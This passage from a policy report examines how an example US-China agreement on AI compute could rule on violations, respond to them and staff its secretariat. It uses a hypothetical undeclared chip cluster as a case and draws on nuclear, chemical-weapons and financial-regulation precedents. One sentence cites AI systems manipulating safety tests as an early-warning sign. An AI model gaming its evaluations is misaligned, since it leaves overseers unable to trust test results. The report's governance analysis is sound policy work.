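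A commission like this can clear up a misunderstanding in private, before either government has taken a public position. It is much less useful when one side is cheating or believes the other is, because the accused government can withhold its agreement indefinitely. A US-China agreement that copied the INF commission would have the same weakness.

### Technical and political judges

The case for letting technical staff declare violations is that they know the evidence and have less reason to favour a government's allies. They could also treat similar cases alike, which the IAEA's Board has arguably failed to do. Attribution of chemical attacks in Syria resumed only after the OPCW's members gave the work to staff whom no single government could dismiss.

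Declaring a violation requires technical knowledge, but someone must also decide whether the breach is serious enough to accuse a government in public. Engineers have neither the training nor the democratic mandate to make that decision. Staff who made it might also lose the cooperation they need for routine inspections. The OPCW reduces this problem by having its investigators name the perpetrator and leaving the legal ruling to member governments.

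Political judges have the opposite strengths. Governments will have to carry out any response, so they are more likely to support a ruling they helped to make. They can also choose when to act, as the IAEA's Board did when it waited to refer Iran until Russia and China were ready in 2006. But governments can use the same discretion to protect a friend or put off an awkward decision. The Board's 454-day wait gained neither Iranian cooperation nor Russian and Chinese support.

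Both arrangements have drawn accusations of bias. When the OPCW's staff gained the power to attribute attacks in 2018, *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), published by the Russian Embassy in Nepal, objected that this would politicise the organisation. When the IAEA's Board, which consists of governments, referred Iran in 2026, Russia, China and Iran objected that it was politicising a technical matter. Russia also had legal objections, but its complaints in both cases suggest that a state may reject an adverse ruling whoever makes it. Drafters should therefore worry more about whether the accused state can prevent a ruling than about finding a judge whom everyone will accept.

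For the example agreement, the best division is probably for technical staff to report and attribute, and for the two governments to declare violations. The governments could block a ruling by doing nothing, so the agreement needs a default rule (an outcome that applies if the deciding body fails to act) like the one for challenge inspections. The technical staff's draft ruling would take effect unless both governments rejected it.

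### An undeclared cluster with incomplete logs

Suppose the American team finds 40,000 H100s in Inner Mongolia. The site is missing from the chip register, and its logs have an 80-day gap. The operator blames the gap on a failed storage system and says the chips were running weather forecasts throughout.

The chip count alone proves that the operator broke the duty to register. An undeclared training run is harder to prove. Running continuously, 40,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over ten weeks, so the 80-day gap is long enough to hide a complete run. In a 30-day gap, the operator could finish only about 41% of a run, and the secretariat would need evidence of computing at other times or other sites before it could suspect a breach of the threshold.

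The agreement should allow a ruling on either of two grounds. One is that an undeclared run above the threshold more likely than not took place. The other, modelled on the IAEA's rule, is that the missing records could hide such a run and the host government has not accounted for the period they covered. Without the second ground, an operator could avoid a ruling by deleting its logs.

This rule could penalise an honest operator whose storage really did fail. China should have time to fill the gap with other evidence, such as electricity records, saved forecasts or backups held elsewhere. The secretariat could re-run samples of the forecasting work to check whether it accounts for the computing used. A ruling based only on missing records should state that the secretariat could not verify compliance, not that it found a secret training run.

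The agreement also needs a rule for when a government is responsible for a company's violation. A company might have hidden the cluster from Beijing, as the South Korean government said its scientists had hidden their experiments. If the United States had to prove that Chinese officials knew, it might never succeed. The agreement could instead make each government answerable for every covered chip on its territory, much as safeguards agreements do for nuclear material. China would then be in breach whether or not its officials knew, but a finding that the company acted alone would make the breach less serious and give China a chance to correct it.

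The duties could be assigned as follows, with illustrative deadlines. The table gives the standard of proof in place of the resources column.

| Duty | Holder | Trigger | Standard of proof | Deadline | Substitute holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The American inspection team | The inspection ends | Facts that the team measured or copied on site, with any objections from Chinese escorts attached | 5 days | The joint technical secretariat |
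| Attribute and draft a ruling | The joint technical secretariat | It receives the report | More likely than not, or a gap in the records that could hide a threshold run | 20 days, the first 10 for China to supply missing records | A panel of one American, one Chinese and a chair from a third country |
| Declare | A commission of the two governments | It receives the draft ruling | The same as for the draft ruling | 10 days | None needed, because the draft takes effect unless both governments reject it |

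The process takes 35 days if everyone meets the deadlines. In that time, the cluster could complete almost half of another threshold run, so the inspectors should leave power meters at the site until the commission rules.

If the secretariat's American and Chinese staff disagreed along national lines, the panel would have another 10 days to decide by majority. Its chair would often have the deciding vote, so the governments should choose the chair before the agreement enters into force, when neither knows which of them will be accused first.

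Both governments must agree to overturn a ruling. If either could reject one alone, the accused would always do so, and the commission would be no more effective than the one under the INF Treaty. China might object that this rule would let the United States insist on a mistaken ruling. That is a real drawback, and the panel should be able to reopen a case if new records turn up.

In an agreement with fifty members, a council could replace the commission. The draft ruling would take effect unless two-thirds of the members voted against it within 10 days. The accuser and the accused could not vote.

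## Deciding who responds to a violation

When the commission's 10 days run out, the draft ruling takes effect and China is officially in breach, but the 40,000 chips in Inner Mongolia can keep running. The Chinese government could have them switched off in an afternoon, and a sensible agreement would give it the first chance to do that. If it refuses, other actors have to respond, and they differ considerably in what they can do.

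### The available responses

| Response | Who can carry it out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of treaty rights | The other parties, or a conference of all members | The violator may stop cooperating in return |
| Loss of shared benefits | The body that distributes the benefits | The violator may not need them |
| Denial of chips and chip-making equipment | Governments of the places where the suppliers operate | Chips already installed keep running |
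| Trade and financial measures | Any government, through its customs service, banks and companies | They also hurt the country that imposes them |
| Security Council sanctions | The Council decides, and every UN member must apply them | Any permanent member can veto them |
| Force | States that the Council authorises, or a state defending itself against an armed attack | The risk of war |

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets either party to a two-party treaty suspend or end it after a material breach by the other. The OPCW's members took a milder step in April 2021, when they voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to remove Syria's vote and its right to hold office in the organisation. Syria had missed a 90-day deadline to declare its remaining chemical weapons. The penalty did not make Assad's government reveal the munitions it had hidden.

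Suspension can also backfire. If the United States responded to the violation by shutting out Chinese inspectors, China would probably shut out American ones, and neither government would know what the other was training. The example agreement should instead take away a narrower privilege, such as the right to make 12 visits a year without giving a reason, and let other monitoring continue.

An organisation that provides benefits can withhold them, as the IAEA's Board did in 2007 when it cut back 22 aid projects in Iran. Chesterman's proposed AI agency could do the same, but the example agreement offers little to withhold because each side receives only information about the other's training runs.

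The Security Council adopted its sanctions on Iran under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers "measures not involving the use of armed force", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The Council could use the same article against a small state that hosted a hidden data centre, but the United States or China would veto sanctions on itself.

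Some proposals include the use of force. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and considers both sanctions and destroying a violator's infrastructure. An undeclared training run is hard to describe as an armed attack, so a state that bombed a data centre could not easily claim self-defence. Between two nuclear powers, the threat of such a strike would be either unconvincing or extremely dangerous.

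### Chip supply as an enforcement tool

Denying chips is more promising, because so few places make them. In a *Foreign Affairs* article of 3 December, Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests what some suppliers could do. The Netherlands could refuse to send lithography machines to badly regulated countries, Germany could block advanced optical equipment, South Korea could withhold memory, and Japan and Taiwan could hold back chip-making materials.

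The example agreement cannot oblige these five to act, because none of them is a party to it. The United States and China would need a supplier protocol, a separate agreement in which the suppliers promise to stop exports after a ruling.

Taiwan's factories matter most to such a protocol, but China regards Taiwan as a province and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and the supplier protocol could use the same wording.

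Chip denial is also slow. The cluster in Inner Mongolia already has its chips, so denial would limit only what China could build in the following years, and that limit would weaken as Chinese factories improve.

The threat works only if the violator has been able to buy chips until then. On 9 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China if the US government received 25% of the sales (Babic and Wong 2026). Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. Under the example agreement, such sales would give China something to lose, but the decision also shows that the US may lift a restriction if offered enough in return.

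### Iraq and the dispute over who could decide on force

Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council adopted on 3 April 1991 after the Gulf War, set out in unusual detail who would do what to eliminate Iraq's banned weapons, and by when. Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear materials and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. The Secretary-General had 45 days to submit a plan for a Special Commission, which would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites and take over the banned weapons. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear work. It had 45 days to plan the removal or destruction of the banned items and, once the Council approved the plan, another 45 days to carry it out.

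Both bodies started quickly, with IAEA inspectors arriving in May and the Special Commission's in June. The deadlines for finishing were far too short, partly because Iraq hid much of what it had. Destroying the declared chemical weapons alone took until 1994.

The resolution was much vaguer about what would happen if Iraq failed to comply. The Council would "take such further steps as may be required", with no indication of who would propose them or when. An embargo was already in place, and the ban on buying Iraqi oil would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament, a decision any permanent member could block. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said she disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations, which gave Iraq less reason to comply. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before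 American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years.

Resolution 1441, which all 15 Council members supported on 8 November 2002, sent inspectors back to Iraq. It declared Iraq in material breach and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to submit a new declaration, and inspectors had 45 days to resume work. Both met their deadlines. If Iraq obstructed the inspectors or lied, they had to report it and the Council had to meet immediately to "consider the situation". The resolution recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences".

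The Council's members had agreed on this text but disagreed about what it allowed. The United States and Britain argued that an earlier resolution of 1990, which authorised force to free Kuwait and restore security in the region, had only been suspended since the ceasefire, and that a further material breach would revive it. They held that the Council had to discuss the breach but did not have to make a second decision before they acted. France, Russia and China replied that only the Council could decide whether a breach justified war. On the day of the vote, they had issued a joint statement saying that the new resolution contained no automatic authority to use force.

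Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised on 7 March 2003 that a second Security Council resolution was the safest legal course, though he thought there was a reasonable case for acting without one. Ten days later he told Parliament that the existing resolutions were sufficient. By then the United States, Britain and Spain had given up on a second resolution for lack of support, and the invasion of Iraq began on 20 March. Investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

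In Iraq, the states with the strongest armies responded themselves when no one had been assigned to do so, although the lack of an assigned responder usually suggests that nothing will happen. The example agreement should therefore list the permitted responses, name who can order each, and state that a ruling does not authorise force.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal, and in January 2016 it ended earlier UN sanctions on Iran. It also contained a way to bring them back, known as snapback, which worked in four steps:

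1. A participant in the deal notifies the Security Council of what it considers significant non-performance.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions relief.
3. If no member proposes such a resolution, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return when the 30 days end.

The vote was on continuing sanctions relief, so a permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto it, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to preserve it. The accusing state needed only to believe that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and did not have to persuade a court or an inspectorate.

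The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. The remaining participants and the Council's president replied that it had lost the right when it left, and the Secretary-General declined to act while the matter was uncertain. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, tried on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October.

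The Council rejected a resolution to keep Iran's sanctions relief on 19 September. A week later, Russia and China proposed a delay until 18 April 2026 to allow more diplomacy, and nine members voted against it, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September. Neither proposal got the nine votes it needed, so no veto decided the outcome. But Russia and China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution, so the outcome still depended on the rule that sanctions return by default.

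Russia, China and Iran reject the result. In a letter of 18 October 2025, described by the Congressional Research Service, they argued that the three European governments had stopped meeting their own commitments and so had no standing to complain. They also said the Europeans had skipped parts of the deal's dispute procedure. On this view, Resolution 2231 expired that day and the sanctions ended with it. The Europeans reply that they followed the resolution. At a Council meeting in the summer of 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, Britain said that six sanctions resolutions were back in force and bound every member state.

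How far states apply the sanctions is hard to establish, partly because the experts who would normally monitor this have not been appointed. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the Council's sanctions committee held no meetings between late September 2025 and early June 2026. It did not approve the eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel or an American update to the list of sanctioned people and organisations, apparently because Russia and China objected. Both countries also blocked the committee's report on its work.

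Some governments treat the sanctions as binding. The European Union reinstated its matching measures within days. The committee received 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze and objected to none, and governments would have had no reason to ask if they thought the freeze had lapsed. Russia and China wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that the US government accuses Russia of breaching the restored resolutions by repeatedly acquiring short-range missiles from Iran and by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Russia denies that the resolutions are in force.

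Snapback protected the decision to restore sanctions from a veto, but the committee that oversees them still had to work by consensus, so two members could stop most of its work. The example agreement needs a default that applies when members disagree, both in deciding on a response and in overseeing it. It should also state in advance that either government may trigger a response by complaining, even if the other accuses it of a separate breach. Otherwise, the accused government could always cite an old grievance to block the complaint.

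### Enforcement through market access

Other international bodies avoid these votes by judging how well a country regulates its own industry and leaving the consequences to its trading partners. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), for example, audits whether governments supervise their airlines properly. In 2015 it warned of serious gaps in Thailand's supervision. ICAO did not ground any aircraft itself, but Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, after Thailand had created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines.

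The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does similar work on money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Trager notes that it began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration, not a treaty. It now has 40 members, up from 16, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a blacklist. Members must apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries. Banks often find it safer to leave those countries, because they can face billions in fines and lose access to dollar payments if they mishandle a risky customer.

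The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set out the consequences of not joining in the treaty itself. From 1990 its parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and from 1993 exports to them. Those countries were exempt if they could show they were following the rules. Every UN member has since joined. The trade rules probably helped, but so did a fund that paid poorer countries' costs and the arrival of affordable substitutes.

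Scher also cites the protocol as a precedent, but warns that the market for the main chemicals was worth around $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing a market with a company's share value exaggerates the gap, though AI is still a much larger industry. Customs officers also have a harder job with AI because, although they could test a refrigerator for a banned gas, they cannot test a car to find out whether an unlicensed model helped design it.

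In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) apply these precedents to AI, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave companies to national regulators. To be certified, a government would need adequate laws and the ability to enforce them. In one version, the government would license training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse to export chips to uncertified jurisdictions or import products that rely on AI from them.

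The proposal's most useful idea is to make enforcing these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally each government would prefer that someone else take on the burden of punishing a violator. Here, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so enforcement would continue unless members acted to stop it. The proposal accepts that governments would find this version harder to agree on, and that the departure of one large market might lead others to leave.

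In his December article, Trager argues that such a body could be running within months, while a binding treaty on the pace of AI development has little chance for now. The body could check whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents by reading American law, without sending inspectors to California. Reading laws is cheap, but it doesn't show whether anyone applies them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) therefore also assesses results, under 11 headings.

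Wagman (2026), who chaired the FATF's risk group, argues for the FATF model in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. She considers nuclear arms control the wrong analogy because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure. She proposes that expert panels from the public and private sectors assess both companies and states. Those that comply would gain market access, while those that fail would face increasingly serious consequences. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential, but that lasting pressure requires a wider coalition such as the G20.

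Certification would still do little about the cluster in Inner Mongolia. An audit of Chinese law would not find it, and Trager and colleagues' proposal excludes AI that governments build for their militaries or intelligence services. If a Chinese ministry had ordered the work for military or intelligence use, China could keep its certificate. Restricting market access is better suited to a government that regulates its companies badly than to one that violates the agreement itself.

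### Agreed brakes

A response can also begin before anyone has proved a violation. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that governments stop trying to negotiate how fast AI should develop and instead agree on when to slow down. They would choose early-warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing. When those signs showed dangerous capabilities approaching faster than the safeguards, specified development work would slow or pause.

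Wagman wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice. She does not expect perfect verification. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* objects to conditional pauses on the ground that states will not restrain a technology they associate with survival and military advantage. It asks whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm. This objection is strong against a pause that relies on good faith but weaker where monitors can see that the chips have stopped, because a power meter is enough to show that a known data centre is idle.

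The example agreement takes 35 days to produce a ruling. In the meantime, it could require an operator that cannot explain its computing to pause the site when inspectors arrive, and let it restart if the secretariat clears it. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, an honest operator with 50,000 H100s would lose $84 million in a 35-day pause. Five unnecessary inspections a year, the number estimated earlier, could cost $420 million. A common fund would have to compensate the operators, or governments would press the secretariat to ignore its alarms.

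### Costs to the punisher and exemptions for the powerful

A government that punishes a large economy also harms its own companies. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, opposes fully separating the American and Chinese economies. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, he puts the loss to the United States at more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade, and expects that separating the two countries' semiconductor industries alone would also harm Taiwanese firms. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by answering American tariffs with controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

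Companies may also find a way around the measures. China Focus's *The Window Before the Workarounds* says that a decade of tariffs and export controls led most American firms in China to reroute their business instead of leaving. It predicts that AI will be different as long as the companies that train large models remain few and close to their governments. That is plausible for training but less so for chips, since American prosecutors allege that chips have been smuggled.

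The $1 trillion estimate is for a sharp break between the two economies. Suspending sales of a few products for a few months would cost far less, and no sales would be lost if the threat of suspension were enough to prevent a violation. Supplier countries could also agree in a protocol to share the losses, so that the Netherlands did not have to bear the full cost of enforcing a promise between two other countries. Even at a lower cost, a government may still decide that its trade is worth more than the agreement.

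The other objection is that large states escape enforcement. Chatham House argues that enforceable AI agreements are politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States has little reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes. Even technical bodies treat large countries leniently. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but put it on neither of its lists. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 without listing it.

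The threat of retaliation can sometimes win a weaker country concessions from a stronger one. Under WTO rules, a country that wins a trade dispute may retaliate unless every member, including the winner, agrees to stop it. Brazil used this rule against American cotton subsidies, and by 2010 it could impose measures worth about $830 million. To avoid them, the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year to support Brazil's cotton industry. However, it kept most of the subsidies, and it later disabled part of the dispute system by blocking appointments to the WTO's appeal court, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019.

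Smaller states might do better together. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's proposal that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept safety tests and independent audits. Trager thinks the United States and China would probably join a standards body if their trading partners did. Market pressure could influence companies that need foreign customers, but it would have much less effect on a secret government project. Several of the smaller states also rely on the United States for their defence.

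### The response row

For the example agreement, responses should become more severe at fixed intervals and take effect unless both governments agree to stop them. Each response has a condition that ends it, which gives the violator a reason to comply. The table lists these conditions in place of the usual resources column. Before the agreement enters into force, trade officials would draw up the tariff list in the last row.

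| Response | Holder | Trigger | Deadline | Substitute holder | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off and seal the cluster | The host government | The ruling takes effect | 3 days | None, because no outsider could do it without force | The operator registers the chips and accounts for the missing records |
| Suspend the violator's visits without a stated reason | The joint technical secretariat | The host misses the deadline for the seal | 1 day | The other government | The secretariat confirms the seal |
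| Stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment | The export licensing offices of the suppliers | No seal 14 days after the ruling | 7 days | The US Commerce Department, for goods made with American technology | The secretariat confirms the seal |
| Raise tariffs on a list of goods | The other government's customs service | No seal 60 days after the ruling | 10 days | None needed, if national law already contains the tariffs | The secretariat confirms the seal |

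If China never switched off the cluster, exports would stop 56 days after the inspection. By then the cluster could have completed about three-quarters of another threshold run. The penalties can leave a violator worse off, but they cannot be relied on to interrupt a run in progress, so the brake during the 35 days matters.

The penalty in the third row works only against China. If the hidden cluster were in Nevada, the substitute holder would belong to the violator's own government, and Taiwan would be unlikely to cut off the country that supplies most of its weapons. China would need another export to withhold, and rare earths are the obvious choice because it refines most of the world's supply. The agreement should name rare earths in that row. Otherwise China would be accepting a penalty that could only be used against it.

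## Giving the named body staff, money and a start date

The joint technical secretariat now has duties in most of the example agreement's tables, but it has no staff, bank account or building. If the Shanghai laboratory declared its run on the first day, nobody would be there to read the declaration. A named body can be unable to act simply because its treaty has not entered into force or the government office it depends on does not exist yet.

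### A monitoring network without inspectors

The nuclear test ban organisation (CTBTO) has money and staff but no start date. At the end of 2025 it had 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It employed 325 people, 33 of them in the division that prepares for on-site inspections. Its budget for 2026 is $139.3 million, the same as in 2025. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but the organisation could not send anyone to the test site because the treaty had not taken effect.

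Inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies it. According to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), all 44 took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. By August 2025, 178 states had ratified, but only 35 of the 44. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

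Each of those nine states can therefore prevent inspections everywhere. The rule was adopted because few governments wanted to give up testing while a nuclear-armed rival stayed outside the treaty. As a result, the inspection division could only practise for three decades. The organisation scheduled a full field exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* describes a plan to send about 150 tonnes of equipment and surrogate inspectors nominated by the signatories.

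The signatories made this progress because they began work before the treaty entered into force. They set up a preparatory commission within two months of opening the treaty for signature, and its secretariat began work in March 1997. They have since budgeted about $3.1 billion for the commission. A preparatory body for the example agreement could likewise hire engineers, test sensors and practise comparing records before either government ratified.

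Even a well-funded preparatory body has trouble collecting its money. By the end of 2025, signatories had paid about 84% of that year's dues, down from roughly 95% a year earlier, and only 104 of the 187 had paid in full. Two governments would fund the secretariat in the example agreement, so either could halve its budget by withholding its share.

Legal access has also been slow. Of the 89 states that host test ban stations, 42 have an agreement in force that governs the organisation's work there and exempts it from taxes and customs duties on its equipment. Without such an agreement, a replacement sensor can be held at customs while the station sends no data.

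### National authorities for chemical weapons

International inspectors also need a counterpart in each country. According to the OPCW, every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must designate or establish a national authority to deal with it and with other members. The UK's national authority, for example, guides companies on what to declare, helps OPCW inspectors visit British industrial and defence sites, and reviews exports of certain chemicals.

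Members must also pass laws, because an authority without legal powers can only ask a company for its records. In October 2003, more than six years after the convention took effect, only about 60% of members had reported their national measures to the OPCW, and about a third said they had laws covering all the key areas. These figures come from *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025), an unsigned blog post, so they deserve some caution. But members adopted an action plan on national laws that same month, which suggests that most had not yet complied. According to the post, members' behaviour still fell short of the treaty's expectations 26 years after it took effect.

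A government with no law compelling companies to declare their plants cannot give the OPCW a complete list of places to inspect. The United States and China could both pass the laws they need for the example agreement. The risk that a member lacks the necessary laws is greater in an agreement with fifty members, some of which might host a foreign company's data centre without having any office that regulates AI.

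### The European Union's missed deadline

The EU AI Act gave each of the EU's 27 governments until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority, which acts against illegal AI systems, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test and certify AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law, notes that these authorities must have adequate money, staff and infrastructure.

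Judging by the European Commission's official list, twenty governments missed the deadline, including those of France, Germany and Italy. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) reported that the list contained only seven countries a month after the deadline. The AI Board, where the governments coordinate their work, postponed its September meeting until late October because most of them were behind schedule.

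By 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both authorities, 12 had done part of the work and six had designated neither, according to the Future of Life Institute. By 9 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, 16 governments still had not finished. The Commission confirmed that six of them had named no authority and ten had taken only provisional decisions that needed formal approval, according to *Ευρώπη* (2026), an article in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

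The exact total is uncertain. The November article puts Hungary among the six, but the Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 decree in which Hungary named both authorities. The institute also counts Denmark as finished since August 2025, whereas B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had yet to appoint a national supervisor. However these two cases are counted, well over half the member states were at least a year late.

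The AI Act gave each government a duty and a deadline, but nobody took over the work when a government missed the deadline. The Commission can take legal action against a member state, but the process is slow. In November, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, was still asking the Commission to start.

The Commission could supervise general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, without waiting for these appointments because its own AI Office does that work. The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover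 or €15 million.

The office used its powers within four weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the office sent model developers formal requests for information about safety and security. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

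But sending questions takes few people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities, but testing several companies' most advanced models at once would demand much more of the office than writing to those companies. The Commission's experience is good evidence for giving urgent work to an existing body, but weaker evidence that 36 people are enough.

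### A staffing example

The example agreement would need the most people at the start, before both governments trust the sensors. Suppose two inspectors are on site at all hours at each of the 40 largest data centres, as the Americans kept a permanent team at Votkinsk. The following figures are illustrative.

Keeping two inspectors on duty at a site at all times takes 17,520 working hours a year (2 × 8,760). If each inspector works 1,700 hours a year after holidays, illness and training, a site needs about 10.3 inspectors. Forty sites would therefore need about 412, and the 200 sites in the earlier example about 2,060. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the number of OPCW inspectors worldwide at about 100, so staffing the 40 sites would take about four times as many people in just two countries.

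Andersson Sundén and colleagues also compare pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The 412 inspectors would cost:

| Pay per inspector | Salaries per year |
|---|---|
| $130,000 | about $54 million |
| $500,000 | about $206 million |
| Half at each rate | about $130 million |

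These sums leave out travel, housing and equipment. The middle figure is about one and a half times the test ban organisation's entire budget, but two governments that wanted this agreement could afford it. It is also small compared with spending in the industry the body would monitor, where 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each cost $3 billion.

Recruitment is the harder problem, because the secretariat would have to find hundreds of people who understand large training runs, are willing to live near a remote data centre, and are acceptable to the other government. Not all of them need an engineer's salary, since a technician can count chips and check seals while an engineer examines the logs. The third row of the table therefore mixes the two rates.

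### Ways to manage with fewer inspectors

Remote monitoring saves the most staff. If sensors monitored the 40 sites, two inspectors could spend two days a week on each, including travel and reports, the equivalent of about one full-time inspector per site. Keeping six analysts on duty at all hours to watch the data would take another 31 people. The total would be about 70 people instead of 412.

But sensors need their own staff and sometimes fail. The test ban organisation employs 181 people in the two divisions that run its stations and process their data. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. The main seismic stations delivered about 88% of their data in 2024. A data centre sensor with that record would deliver no data for about 44 days a year, long enough for a large site to complete a threshold run. The secretariat would also depend on the host for electricity,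 network connections and permission to make repairs, so it would be less independent than if it had inspectors on site. The example agreement treats missing data as an anomaly, which limits this problem but leads to more visits.

Rotation means moving a smaller number of teams between sites. Ten pairs on duty at all hours would need about 103 inspectors, close to the number the OPCW has. If the secretariat sent them to ten of the 40 sites, chosen at random each week, a site doing four weeks of undeclared training would have a 68% chance of hosting a team in at least one of those weeks. An operator could pause the training when a team arrived, though that would slow the training down. Teams that move often are less likely to become friendly with an operator, but they know each site less well and rely more on what the operator tells them.

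The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say drives a loss of expertise. In AI, a term limit might also lead inspectors to go easy on companies that could hire them next. To reduce that risk, the secretariat could pay departing inspectors for a year if they agree not to work for any company they inspected during that time. With 412 inspectors and a seven-year limit, about 59 would leave each year, and paying each of them $500,000 would cost roughly $29 million a year.

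Secondment, in which an employer lends its staff for a fixed period, reduces how many people the secretariat must recruit and pay. Governments already lend experts to the test ban organisation free of charge. If the two governments lent half of the 412 inspectors and kept paying them, the secretariat's salary bill would halve, but the work would still take 412 people.

Seconded inspectors have a reason to please the employer they will return to. This matters little in an American inspection team, which is supposed to work for the American government, but much more in the secretariat, whose staff attribute responsibility and draft rulings. The secretariat should therefore use seconded engineers for visits and sensor repairs, and leave rulings to permanent staff. Borrowing engineers from AI companies would be even riskier, because they would see a competitor's secrets.

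### What to settle before the agreement starts

Inspectors cannot start until they pass security vetting, which can take months. The governments should therefore agree at signature which rooms and records inspectors may see, what they may take away, and what penalties they face for leaks. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked for an inspected company would exclude many of the best candidates. Keeping inspectors away from their former employers' sites for a few years would be enough.

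The governments could assign the preparations like any other duty. The deadlines below are illustrative and, unless otherwise stated, run from the day of signature.

| Preparation | Holder | Deadline | If the holder misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit two years' budget | Both finance ministries, half each | 30 days | The other government may lend the missing half |
| Hire the first 100 inspectors | The secretariat's director, whom the agreement names | 180 days | Each government lends engineers from a list attached to the agreement |
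| Approve inspectors and issue visas | The host government | 30 days after it receives each name | The name counts as approved, and the visa is due within 5 days |
| Give the national authority its legal powers | Each government, through its legislature where necessary | 180 days | A ministry named in the agreement does the work under existing law |
| Begin declarations, chip registration and inspections | The holders in the earlier tables | 180 days, or on ratification if that is sooner | The agreement applies provisionally, as far as national law allows |

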